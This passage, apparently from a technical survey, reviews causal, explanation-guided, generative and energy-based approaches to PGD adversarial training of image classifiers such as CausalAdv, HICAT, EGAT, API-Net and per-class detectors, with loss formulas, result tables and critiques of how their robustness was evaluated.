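image, label, network weights → perturbation
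image, perturbation → altered image
```

Content corresponds to the causal signal and style to the confounder signal. Zhang and colleagues assume that content and style are independent, so style and label are unrelated across all pictures. Style and label become related once the image is known, because content and style together produce the image.

Suppose half of all pictures contain a black cat, half contain a deep shadow, and the two are independent. Either one produces a dark patch. Among pictures with a dark patch, a third have only the cat, a third only the shadow, and a third both, so the probability of a cat is 2/3. It rises to 1 if there is no shadow and falls to 1/2 if there is one. Among these pictures, the shadow therefore carries information about the label "cat", although it doesn't affect whether a cat is present.

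To locate the weakness, Zhang and colleagues split the prediction by style s:

P(Y|X) = Σ_s P(s|X) P(Y|X, s)

They reason that a perturbation too small to see can hardly change the style, so an attack must work through P(Y|X, s), the association between style and label. They conclude that networks are vulnerable because they rely too much on this association.

Much of this conclusion follows from Zhang and colleagues' assumption that adversarial perturbations alter only nuisance factors, since a change to the content would also change people's answers. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that many tiny changes add up, fits the same observations without referring to style. Using style is also not always a mistake. In the example, a classifier that uses the shadow can identify a cat with full confidence whenever a dark patch appears without a shadow, while one that ignores the shadow can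 never exceed two-thirds confidence.

### The loss, term by term

CausalAdv has a main classifier, h, and a second classifier, g, that reads only a style representation. Both use the same learned features. For an image x, its label y and a PGD perturbation δ, the loss is

CE(h(x + δ), y) + γ CE(h(x), y) + λ [ CE(g(x + δ), y) + β CE(g(x), y) ]

where CE is cross-entropy. The first term is ordinary PGD training, and the second adds the clean image. The terms in square brackets train the style classifier on the same two images. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 throughout and λ to 0.5 or 1, depending on the version and the data.

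CausalAdv was tested in two versions. CausalAdv-M sets γ to zero, so it becomes PGD training when λ is also zero. CausalAdv-T replaces the label in the first term with the network's own prediction for the clean image, and it becomes TRADES without the style terms. PGD training and TRADES are therefore natural baselines for the two versions, because they use the same attack without the causal part.

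Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to predict the label from style because they want the association between the two to be the same for clean and attacked images, so that an attacker has no difference to exploit. They do not try to remove the association, even though style is supposed to be the problem.

### Separating content from style

The network first turns an image into a list of features, r. The main classifier multiplies r by a weight matrix W_c to get one score per label, and Zhang and colleagues treat these scores as the content. For the style, they use another matrix, W_s, chosen so that

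W_s M W_cᵀ = 0

where M is the covariance matrix of the features. This condition makes every style value uncorrelated with every label score.

For example, two features, r₁ and r₂, might each have variance 1 and have covariance 0.5, with the main classifier using only r₁. The condition then gives the style as r₂ − 0.5r₁, whose covariance with r₁ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Using r₂ itself as the style would not work, because it is correlated with r₁.

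Zero correlation implies independence if the features are jointly normal, but the features of a trained network need not be. A more basic problem is that "content" here means whatever the main classifier uses. If that classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, the grass counts as content, and the projection does not correct this.

Perfect separation would also make the style classifier g useless. If the scores determined the label exactly and the style were independent of the scores, the style would contain no information about the label, and g would do no better than guessing. The style terms can improve the network's training only if the separation is imperfect or the main classifier's scores leave out some of the evidence.

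The added noise stands in for the back-door adjustment's sum over all possible styles. Zhang and colleagues treat the computed style μ as the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If g is linear, with a weight vector w_j for each label j, they can bound the average loss without drawing any samples:

average loss ≤ log Σ_j exp( (w_j − w_y)·μ + (σ²/2) ‖w_j − w_y‖² )

The last part raises the score of every wrong label, so the style classifier has to favour the correct label by a wider margin. If there are two labels, the correct one leads by 2, σ = 1, and the squared distance between the weight vectors is 1, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.20.

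### Where PGD enters

One CausalAdv training step looks like this:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← PGD attack on the main classifier h
    compute the features of x and of x + δ
    main loss  ← CE of h on x + δ, plus γ times CE of h on x
    style loss ← CE of g on the style of x + δ, plus β times CE of g on the style of x
    update the weights to reduce main loss + λ · style loss
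```

PGD appears only in the attack line, where it targets only h. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack takes 10 steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. For MNIST, it takes 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. These are the conventional settings for PGD training, so any gain must come from the style terms in the weight update.

### What the style terms add

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The AutoAttack figures come from a larger network, and the rest from a ResNet-18.

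| Training | Clean | PGD-20, best checkpoint | C&W, 20 steps, best checkpoint | PGD-20, end of training | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 51.00% | 46.38% | 49.58% |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42% | 54.44% | 52.51% | 51.82% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 51.39% | 52.80% | 52.46% |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22% | 54.55% | 52.95% | 53.64% | 54.09% |

Under AutoAttack, the style terms add 2.0 points of robust accuracy to PGD training and 1.6 to TRADES. Without these terms, PGD training keeps about 96% of its robust accuracy and TRADES keeps about 97%. On CIFAR-100, under the 20-step C&W attack, the terms add 1.4 points to PGD training and 1.7 to TRADES.

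Under PGD-20, the gain over PGD training is 5.4 points at the end of training and 2.5 at the best checkpoint. Much of the late gain therefore comes from a reduction in robust overfitting, which early stopping also reduces.

Some of the remaining gain comes with lower clean accuracy. CausalAdv-M is 3.1 points less accurate on clean images than PGD training, and adjusting β in TRADES allows a similar trade. With λ = 0.2, CausalAdv-T has a clean accuracy of 81.72%, slightly above that of TRADES, but its advantage shrinks to 0.4 points under PGD-20 and 0.5 under the C&W attack.

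CausalAdv-M's advantage over PGD training also depends on the form of the style classifier g. The best-checkpoint figures in the table match those that Zhang and colleagues report for a neural network g, but the bound on the average loss requires a linear one. With a linear g, the advantage falls to 1.4 points under PGD-20 and 0.4 under the C&W attack.

### Are the gains causal?

Zhang and colleagues ran several checks for gradient masking. At the end of training, CausalAdv-M's accuracy was 59.17% under FGSM, 51.82% under PGD-20 and 48.05% under PGD-100, so stronger attacks did more damage, as expected without gradient masking. But increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points, while the same change lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points in a comparison of six other CIFAR-10 models by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. The 20-step attack had apparently not converged on CausalAdv-M,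 so the model's lead under PGD-20 is less reliable than its lead under AutoAttack.

They also built an adaptive attack by adding the style terms to the attack's loss. Accuracy under this attack was 51.68%, almost the same as under PGD-20 and well above accuracy under ordinary PGD with 100 steps. This result is weak evidence of robustness because the adaptive attack did less damage than the longer standard attack.

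The gains could also have a non-causal explanation. Training the style classifier also pushes the shared features to support the correct label under attack in directions that the main classifier ignores. An extra classifier that uses randomly chosen features might help in the same way. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a control, so their ablation measures the value of the additional terms but does not show that they work because they separate style from content.

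All four models used a weight decay of 0.0002, well below the 0.0005 that worked much better for Pang and colleagues. The comparison is fair because the models share this setting, but the gain might be smaller over a better-tuned baseline.

The most direct evidence for the mechanism is a test in which Zhang and colleagues sorted images by how much the attack shifted the predicted label probabilities. CausalAdv-M did better than PGD training on the images with large shifts. This fits their account, but almost any method that stabilises predictions should help most on those images.

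Debbi (2024), whose similarly named method *CausAdv* detects adversarial examples, objects that CausalAdv needs images with rich style information and may not work on simple data such as MNIST. He also wrongly states that its developers tested it only on CIFAR. In their MNIST tests, the style terms raised accuracy under PGD-40 from 95.75% to 96.37% for PGD training and from 96.55% to 96.72% for TRADES. These small gains are compatible with his objection, though the baselines left little room for improvement.

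### Stored confounders and instrumental variables

DICE, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2022, separates the two signals in the image itself. According to Ness and colleagues, it computes the gradient of a reference classifier's loss for every pixel, and sets a pixel to zero if the largest gradient among its three colour values exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, it zeroes a pixel whose gradients are 0.01, 0.08 and 0.03. The remaining pixels form a confounder sample.

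The program stores these samples in a buffer. For the back-door adjustment, it sums over the stored samples instead of all possible confounders.

CausalAdv imitates other styles with random noise around a computed value. DICE uses backgrounds from real photographs, which are more varied and realistic than noise, but it is limited to those in its buffer.

The mask depends on how the reference classifier makes its predictions. A large gradient shows that the classifier's loss is sensitive to a pixel, but that pixel may not determine the label. If the classifier relies on snow to recognise a husky, the mask may delete the snow and leave the dog among the confounders. When the classifier is very confident, the gradient can also nearly vanish, so few pixels exceed a fixed threshold.

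DICE also trains on adversarial examples, so its robustness under attack doesn't by itself show that the masks or the buffer help. Showing that would require a comparison with the same network and the same attack but without the stored samples.

Other researchers address the confounders with an instrumental variable, a quantity that influences the input, is independent of the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the input. Suppose an input X is the sum of an instrument R and a confounder C, which are independent and have variance 1, and the outcome is Y = bX + C. An ordinary regression of Y on X gives b + 0.5, because C contributes to both X and Y. Dividing the covariance of R and Y by the covariance of R and X gives exactly b, because R is independent of C.

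Debbi describes one such network, CiiV, by Tang and colleagues. It is trained with cross-entropy and a causal penalty for relying on confounders, and it intervenes through an instrumental variable. CiiV improved robustness on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues object that it makes a strong assumption, that adversarial vulnerability results from confounding. Their own method makes a similar assumption by attributing the vulnerability to style.

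### When the background helps

Removing the influence of the background can also remove useful evidence. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the backgrounds out of 50 photographs from each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell for many classes, but for others it hardly changed or rose. They therefore designed HICAT, a training method that sets how much of the background's influence to remove for each image.

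HICAT runs PGD in two directions. The usual attack raises the loss, and a reversed version lowers it, producing an "inverse" example that the network classifies with more confidence than the original. Earlier methods used the predictions on such easy images as targets for the attacked ones. Luo and colleagues found that the reversed attack tends to shift the network's attention to the background, so they correct the target first:

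z* = z − w · z_B

Here z is the list of label scores for the easy image, z_B is the list of scores when only its background is visible, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the easy image scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and its background alone scores 0.5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". With w = 0.8, the corrected scores are 4.6 and 1.4, and the probability of "cat" rises from 88% to 96%.

The full loss is

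L_AT + λ₁ L_CC + λ₂ L_FLOE

where L_AT is an existing adversarial loss such as that of TRADES. L_CC is the KL divergence between the corrected target and the prediction for the attacked image. L_FLOE rewards scores that point away from the direction of the background scores.

To set w, Luo and colleagues replace the object with noise and let a separate classifier compare the two pictures. Let d be the probability of the correct label for the whole image minus its probability for the background alone. Their bias score simplifies to

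b = d / (|d| + ξ), with w = (1 − b)/2

where ξ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The score therefore hardly registers how large the difference is. With ξ = 0.001, a difference of 0.05 gives b = 0.98 and a difference of 0.9 gives b = 0.999. A small network then learns to predict b from the image, and its predictions can take intermediate values.

The sign of b is also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues take a positive b to mean that the background is helpful or neutral. But b is positive whenever the object adds to the classifier's confidence, which it usually does even if the background is misleading. Comparing the whole image with the object alone, as they did in their ImageNet test, would show whether the background helps.

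### HICAT with and without its causal terms

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the training attack takes ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet it takes two steps to save computation. Two steps may be enough at small budgets, since even single-step FGSM training did not collapse on ImageNet at 4/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments. At that budget, HICAT reached 42.85% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, compared with 41.70% for its predecessor DHAT, which always subtracts the full background scores.

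An ablation on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 shows how much each part contributes:

| Training loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss only | 78.10% | 48.21% |
| With corrected targets, w = 0.5 for every image | 78.85% | 49.18% |
| With corrected targets, w predicted for each image | 79.03% | 49.81% |
| Full HICAT | 79.28% | 50.25% |

The causal terms add 2.0 points of robust accuracy, close to the gain in CausalAdv, and here clean accuracy also rises. The method achieves about half of the robustness gain with a fixed w, without diagnosing individual images.

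The ablation also appears to include a run with the bias estimator on but neither of the loss terms that use it. That run should match the baseline, but its robust accuracy is 0.5 points higher. If this gap is ordinary variation between training runs, some of the other differences in the table are not much larger than noise.

On a larger network, replacing a fixed w with a predicted one raised robust accuracy from 52.99% to 54.56%. Using SAM, a large segmentation model, to locate the objects raised it further, to 56.10%. This is some of the better evidence for the causal account, because the gain depends on how well the method separates object and background. However, SAM also adds information from its own training, and even the default masks come from a robust classifier trained by others, so part of HICAT's advantage over simpler methods may come from that earlier training.

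These models are much less robust than the best ones. With 200,000 generated images and a very large network, HICAT reached 62.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 74.97% for the 2025 model from Wu and colleagues. The two differ in architecture and training data, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the causal terms.

### Guiding where the network looks

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, try to control the evidence that a network uses by training on its explanations. Their method, EGAT, computes a heatmap of the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. It penalises the network if the heatmap changes under attack or if it differs from a guide that marks the important regions:

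L = L_cls + λ₁ L_adv + λ₂ L_egl + λ₃ L_reg

L_cls is the loss on clean images. L_adv contains the KL divergence between clean and attacked predictions, as in TRADES, plus the difference between the two heatmaps. L_egl compares the heatmap with the guide, and L_reg trains on blends of two images with the same label. The attack is ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255.

Drawing guides by hand takes a lot of work, so Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of each image instead. This is a crude substitute, because it marks a bright sky as important and a black dog as unimportant. Hand-drawn guides improved clean accuracy on unfamiliar photo collections, in one case from 46.6% to 56.8%.

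The reported gains in robustness are very large. On LabelMe, a collection of everyday photographs, EGAT had 55.7% robust accuracy, while the best of seven other methods had 7.3%. But neither plain PGD training nor TRADES was among the seven. The ablation is more informative. It covers four photo collections and four sets of wildlife pictures from camera traps, and it gives these robust accuracies for seven of them:

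| Images | Without L_adv | Without L_egl | Full EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 11.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 7.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| VOC2007 | 17.2% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Camera location 38 | 36.2% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Camera location 43 | 18.9% | 49.6% | 48.3% |
| Camera location 46 | 4.4% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| Camera location 100 | 26.6% | 62.4% | 55.3% |

On Caltech101, the eighth dataset, the guide raised robust accuracy from 97.3% to 98.2%. Averaged over all eight, removing the guide raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points, while removing the adversarial term eliminated most of it. The comparison doesn't completely isolate PGD, because the version without L_egl keeps the heatmap penalties in the other terms.

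Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guide can reduce robustness somewhat, but defend it as a way to get better explanations. The evidence for better explanations is also mixed. One of their measures is how far the predicted probability falls when the program erases the highlighted region. A larger fall means the network depended more on that region. The guide improved this measure on four of the eight image sets and worsened it on the other four.

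Their theoretical argument has a similar weakness. They bound the change in prediction when only the background changes, by an amount Δ:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ κ_bg ‖Δ‖ + (κ_Φ/2) ‖Δ‖²

κ_bg measures how sensitive the prediction is to the background, and κ_Φ how quickly the explanation changes. The bound holds for any sufficiently smooth model. Chen and colleagues conclude that EGAT is provably more stable than ordinary adversarial training, but this requires EGAT to have smaller constants. The loss encourages that without guaranteeing it.

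Chen and colleagues tested EGAT with four attacks, including PGD at budgets up to 0.04, but not with AutoAttack. Penalties on heatmaps change the network's gradients, so a test that includes gradient-free attacks would be particularly useful.

### When the attacker changes causes

In all these methods, the attacker can change every pixel independently. That makes little sense for data such as loan applications, where one feature affects another. A structural causal model describes these effects with equations. Each equation computes a feature from its causes and a background term, u, that covers everything else. For example:

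income = u₁

savings = 0.5 · income + u₂

An attacker who raises income by 1 also raises savings by 0.5, unless the attacker changes savings separately. Write F for the function that computes all the features from the background terms, and u for the terms that reproduce a particular applicant x. In the inner problem, F(u + δ) then takes the place of x + δ:

max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, F(u + δ), y)

PGD needs only a small change, which is to compute the gradient with respect to δ through F. The gradient for income then includes half of the gradient for savings. The step and the projection stay the same because the budget limits only the attacker's own changes, not their consequences.

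A causal attack can be stronger or weaker than an ordinary one at the same ε. Suppose a classifier adds income and savings, and ε = 1. An ordinary attack can shift the total by 2. The causal attack can shift it by 2.5, because raising income by 1 also raises savings by 0.5. If the classifier subtracts savings from income instead, the ordinary attack can still shift the result by 2, but the causal attack can shift it by only 1.5. Robust accuracies under the two attacks are therefore not comparable, even at the same ε.

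The same idea applies to algorithmic recourse, which means advising people how to change an unfavourable decision. The advice should still work if the applicant's circumstances turn out slightly different, so the problem is to find the cheapest action a for which the classifier approves

F(u + δ + a) for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Suppose approval requires income plus savings of at least 10, and an applicant has an income of 5 and savings of 3. Raising income by a adds 1.5a to the total, so an increase of 1.33 is just enough. With ε = 0.2, unfavourable changes can lower the total by 0.5, so the recommended increase must be 1.67 to be robust.

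For a fairness test, the attacker may also set a protected attribute, such as sex, to any value a′ without using up the budget:

max over a′ and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, F_{a′}(u + δ), y)

F_{a′} recomputes every feature that the attribute affects. If the decision changes with δ = 0, the model treats the applicant differently from an otherwise identical person with another value of the attribute.

These formulations depend on knowing the equations. If income actually adds 0.2 to savings, not the assumed 0.5, the attack can shift the sum of income and savings by 2.2 rather than 2.5, and training prepares the model for the wrong combinations of changes. For photographs, nobody has equations that connect one pixel to another. In the CausalAdv graph, the perturbation affects only the altered image, so an attacker who intervenes on the perturbation faces the same inner problem as in ordinary PGD training.

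## How is PGD training applied to classifiers that also model the data?

A generative classifier scores each class by how likely the image is under that class, and chooses the class with the highest score. PGD training has to protect all these scores, which makes it slower and more error-prone than for an ordinary network. Some researchers have avoided this difficulty by building a generative classifier around a single PGD-trained network, while others have trained one detector per class. More recently, researchers have trained one network both to classify images and to model them.

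### Why the attack is harder to compute

The score of class k is s_k(x) = log p(x|k) + log p(k). The classifier labels a picture of a cat correctly as long as s_cat is the highest score. An attacker can lower s_cat or raise the score of a wrong class such as "dog". The gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines both changes, with one term for each class.

An ordinary network computes the scores for all classes in one forward pass, and one backward pass gives the gradient. A generative classifier may need a separate reconstruction of the image, or a separate network, for each class. If each of ten classes has its own network of ordinary size, PGD-10 training takes 110 pairs of forward and backward passes per image instead of 11.

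*API-Net* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes further obstacles in classifiers with hidden variables. These models have several components that are hard to optimise together. One is usually an inference network, which proposes hidden variables for each image, and an attacker can fool it like any other network. An earlier design replaced the inference network with a direct search for the best hidden variables. The attacker's gradient then has to pass through the search that produces each class score.

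### A generative classifier built on one network

Dong and colleagues' answer is to make the hidden variable z the clean image behind a possibly attacked input x. They write z = x + Δ, where Δ is a small correction, or "anti-perturbation". From a lower bound on log p(x, y), they derive the rule

p(y|x) ≈ softmax over classes c of [ max_{‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε_ap} log p_θ(c | x + Δ) ]

Here p_θ is a single PGD-trained network, and ε_ap limits the correction. For each class, the program uses PGD to search for the small correction that makes the image look most like that class, then compares the results.

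Suppose a classifier gives an attacked picture of a cat probabilities of 0.35 for "cat" and 0.60 for "dog". The best correction towards "cat" might raise the probability of "cat" to 0.96, and the best correction towards "dog" might raise the probability of "dog" to 0.84. If the other classes are negligible, the final probability of "cat" is 0.96/(0.96 + 0.84), or 53%, so the picture is again labelled correctly. Because a correction can also raise the wrong class's probability, its size matters. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-40 was 55.1% with a correction size ε_ap of 6/255 and peaked at 63.1% with 14/255.

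This classifier is generative only in a limited sense. The bound also contains log p(x), but the rule omits that term because it is the same for every class. The rule therefore uses only an ordinary network's p(y|z), which cannot show that an image is unlikely under every class.

PGD training is now possible because there is only one network to attack. The training attack takes seven steps within 8/255 and ignores the correction, computing its gradient as if z were equal to x. The program then runs eight correction steps for each of the ten classes, which adds 80 passes per image. Dong and colleagues compared the result with other methods on the same ResNet-18 architecture, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

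| Method | Clean | PGD-40 | C&W, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.2% | 47.5% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 82.8% | 52.1% | 48.9% |
| API-Net | 81.3% | 63.1% | 54.6% |

API-Net's lead over TRADES is 11 points under PGD-40 but less than six under the C&W attack. Its accuracy differs by 8.6 points between the two attacks, compared with less than one point for the PGD-trained network. Cross-entropy PGD is therefore a poor measure of API-Net's robustness, and a better attack might lower its accuracy further. All the attacks tested use gradients, and they only approximate the gradient through the correction search. Dong and colleagues argue that the gradients are sound because following them for 1,000 steps turns other pictures into recognisable cars. This is good evidence about the underlying network, but it doesn't test whether the attacks handle the search well.

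ME-Net, a competitor of API-Net that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, had a similar weakness. Its accuracy in the same comparison was 55.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced about 50% accuracy on an adversarially trained version, then reduced it to 32% by averaging the gradient over 40 random draws.

### One detector per class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, gave each class k its own detector h_k, a network that outputs a high score for images of that class and a low score for everything else. They trained it with the objective

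min_θ E_{x not in k} [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + E_{x in k} [ L(h_k(x), 1) ]

The training is asymmetrical because PGD alters images from other classes but not images from the detector's own class. To train the cat detector, PGD changes pictures of dogs, ships and so on to raise their cat score, and the detector learns to reject them.

Yin and colleagues first wanted to detect attacks on an existing classifier. If an attack makes that classifier label an image "cat", the image must really belong to another class, so the cat detector needs to recognise only images from other classes that have been altered to pass as cats. Strictly, the inner maximum should cover only perturbations that fool the classifier. Yin and colleagues dropped this condition because the maximum over all perturbations is at least as large, so training can safely minimise that instead.

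The objective resembles that of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Here PGD replaces the generator. Without a limit on the perturbation, PGD could turn non-cats into perfect imitations of cats, and the detector would end up giving every image the same score. The limit prevents this, so the detector retains some information about how likely each image is.

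Yin and colleagues therefore treated each detector's raw output as an unnormalised log-likelihood and chose the class with the highest output. They called this the generative classifier. They also tested an integrated classifier, in which an ordinary network chooses the label and that label's detector can reject the image.

The training attack on CIFAR-10 used 40 steps of 0.5/255 within a budget of 8/255. Ten steps of 2/255 could cover the same total distance, 20/255, but Yin and colleagues report that this larger step size, used by Mądry and colleagues, did not make their detectors robust. Detectors trained with the smaller steps held up well against longer attacks. The detector for the first class ranked a random clean image of its own class above a random attacked image from another class 92.3% of the time under the training attack and 92.0% under a 500-step attack.

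### What a better attack did to the detectors

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence for their re-tests because its designers seemed to have done everything right. The detectors were simple networks with no obvious gradient masking, and the original evaluation included an adaptive attack. Its weakness was the loss. To attack the generative classifier, Yin and colleagues had maximised

max_{i≠y} h_i(x′)

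which raises the highest wrong score but ignores the correct one. Suppose the scores are 3 for "cat", the correct label, and 1 for "dog". One perturbation raises them to 6 and 4, and another changes them to 2 and 3.5. The attack prefers the first perturbation because 4 is more than 3.5, but only the second changes the label.

Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target class t and maximised

h_t(x′) − max_{i≠t} h_i(x′)

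until the target led by a small margin. After that, the attack raised h_t alone, so that the system would not reject the image for low confidence. They ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 55% to 37% for the generative classifier and from 30% to 11% for the integrated one. Both figures are below what ordinary PGD training achieves. Using 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues considered their estimate close to the true value.

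They traced the problem to the training objective, which trains the detectors for the wrong classes to give attacked images low scores but doesn't train the correct detector to keep its score high. An attacker can exploit this by lowering the correct detector's score, which the training attack never does.

On MNIST, Yin and colleagues reported that their generative classifier remained fairly robust at ε = 0.4, where the PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 94.1% of attacked digits. Both models were trained at ε = 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested only the CIFAR-10 detectors, but the MNIST evaluation used the same weak loss.

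### A second attempt with smaller detectors

Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, returned to the idea with detectors small enough for a fairer comparison. The 2019 classifier had about ten times the capacity of its discriminative rival. The new one combined ten narrow networks whose total size was similar to that of one ResNet-50. The detector for class k maximises

E_{x~p_k} [ log D_k(x) ] + E_{x~p_0} [ min_{‖x′−x‖₂ ≤ ε} log(1 − D_k(x′)) ]

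where D_k(x) is the detector's output turned into a probability, p_k is the distribution of images in class k, and p_0 is the distribution of images from elsewhere. A varied outside collection could serve as p_0 and should help the detector learn what its class looks like. Yin used only the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, because the discriminative baseline had no outside data either.

Each detector gives a likelihood only up to an unknown constant, and the constants may differ between classes. The classifier therefore chooses the class k with the largest d_k(x) + c_k, where d_k is the raw score used to compute D_k and c_k is a correction learned afterwards. The learned corrections were tiny, between −0.07 and 0.07, and changed clean accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%.

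The paper compares the detectors with a PGD-trained ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

| Classifier | Training budget (ℓ2) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors | 0.3 | 88.12% | 72.27% |
| PGD-trained ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 90.83% | 70.17% |

The detectors' measured lead grew as the test budget increased. However, the attack on them probably overstates their robustness. Yin cites Tramèr and colleagues as the attack's source, but the formula in the paper maximises only one wrong score at a time, then keeps the perturbation with the highest wrong score, without ever lowering the correct score. Correcting this omission lowered the 2019 classifier's measured robustness by 18 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that the detectors are more robust. Yin also selected the detectors' checkpoints using the test images, which favours them slightly.

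The paper offers a way to close the gap in the training objective, which is to also use PGD attacks to lower the scores of images from the detector's own class and train the detector to keep those scores high. In an ablation on one class's detector, this improved separation under attack but worsened it on clean images.

### The energy hidden in an ordinary classifier

Using a separate detector for each class is awkward when there are hundreds of classes. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) showed that the scores a single ordinary classifier gives to each image and label can serve as a model of the data.

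An energy-based model describes probabilities through a function E, called the energy:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Low energy means high probability. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute for images. Let f(x)[y] be a classifier's logit for label y, and define the joint energy as

E(x, y) = −f(x)[y]

so that p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z. Adding up over all labels gives p(x), and therefore the energy of the image alone:

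E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f(x)[k])

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the usual softmax probabilities, so the classifier's predictions don't change. Cross-entropy then has a simple form:

L(x, y) = −log p(y|x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the first label is correct, E(x, y) is −4, E(x) is about −4.17, and the loss is 0.17.

Ordinary cross-entropy training leaves the energy E(x) partly arbitrary. Adding 10 to every logit of an image lowers its energy by 10 but doesn't change its label probabilities. The training loss doesn't reward low energy on real images, so E(x) may be a poor measure of how realistic an image is.

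### What a PGD step does to the energy

An untargeted PGD attack follows the gradient of the loss, which is now

∇ₓL = ∇ₓE(x, y) − ∇ₓE(x)

The attack thus tends to raise the joint energy of the image with its correct label and to lower the energy of the image alone. If an attack changes the logits in the example from 4, 2 and 1 to 3, 6 and 1, E(x, y) rises from −4 to −3, E(x) falls from −4.17 to −6.05, and the loss rises to 3.05. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label t, so it pushes E(x, t) down and E(x) up.

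Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, measured the energy of attacked images under a classifier trained without adversarial examples. They attacked test images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with PGD-40 at 8/255. The attacked images had much lower energy than the natural ones, with almost no overlap, and more attack steps lowered the energy further. Lower energy means higher likelihood, so the classifier's implicit model of the data assigned the attacked images a higher likelihood than the natural ones.

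The usual argument for generative classifiers predicts the opposite, that adversarial examples should look unlikely. But the energy came from a network that was never trained to model images, so the finding doesn't show whether adversarial examples are unlikely under a trained generative model.

Beadini and Masi used the difference to build a detector that flags any image with suspiciously low energy. They then designed an attack to evade it, High-Energy PGD, which maximises

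L(x + δ, y) + λE(x + δ)

With λ = 1, the two E(x + δ) terms cancel, leaving only E(x + δ, y). The attack then lowers the logit of the correct label, and making the other logits extreme does not improve its objective.

*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the Lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) compared more attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. PGD lowered E(x) sharply, targeted APGD raised it, and Square Attack and the C&W attack left it almost unchanged. Low energy is therefore typical of attacks that maximise cross-entropy but not of adversarial examples in general, so a detector that flags low energy can miss other attacks.

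### Smoother energy in robust classifiers

PGD-trained networks limit how far an attack can shift an input's energy. Mirza and colleagues tested eight robust CIFAR-10 models whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 49% to 71%. They measured the energy difference E(x) − E(x*) between every test image x and its attacked version x*. The differences clustered more closely around zero in the more robust models. Mirza and colleagues describe this as a smoother energy landscape.

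The pattern is a correlation, and the models also differed in architecture and training data. Smoothness also depends on the scale of the logits. Halving every logit generally shrinks the energy differences but changes no prediction, so true robust accuracy stays the same. Comparing the models at a common logit scale would be more convincing.

The energy also changes during robust overfitting. In PGD training, clean and attacked training images had similar energies at first. Late in training the energies diverged steeply, at the same time as test error under attack began to rise. With TRADES the difference stayed almost constant. Mirza and colleagues explain this by rewriting the TRADES penalty in terms of energy:

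KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x*) ) = E_{k~p(y|x)} [ E(x*, k) − E(x, k) ] + E(x) − E(x*)

The attacked image's energies therefore always appear alongside those of the clean image, whereas plain PGD training has no such reference point.

Mirza and colleagues turned the finding into a training method, WEAT, which weights each image's loss by its energy. In their published code, the weight is 1/log(1 + exp(|E(x)|)), which is 1.44 at an energy of zero and about 0.1 at −10. The weighting shifts training towards higher-energy images, because they found that low-energy images contribute more to overfitting. With a ResNet-18, the more robust version of WEAT reached 49.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.46% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it reached 25.63%, compared with 24.29% for TRADES. These gains are small, so the energy account has so far been more useful for describing PGD training than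 for improving it.

### Why PGD-trained classifiers can draw

A PGD-trained classifier can produce recognisable images without being trained to. The images come from a targeted PGD attack with a very large perturbation budget, which starts from a blurry random image and raises the score of one class, for example "horse", until the network is highly confident. In an ordinary network, patterns that mean nothing to people can produce this confidence. PGD training makes the network insensitive to many such patterns, so the attack has to add larger structures that look like parts of a horse.

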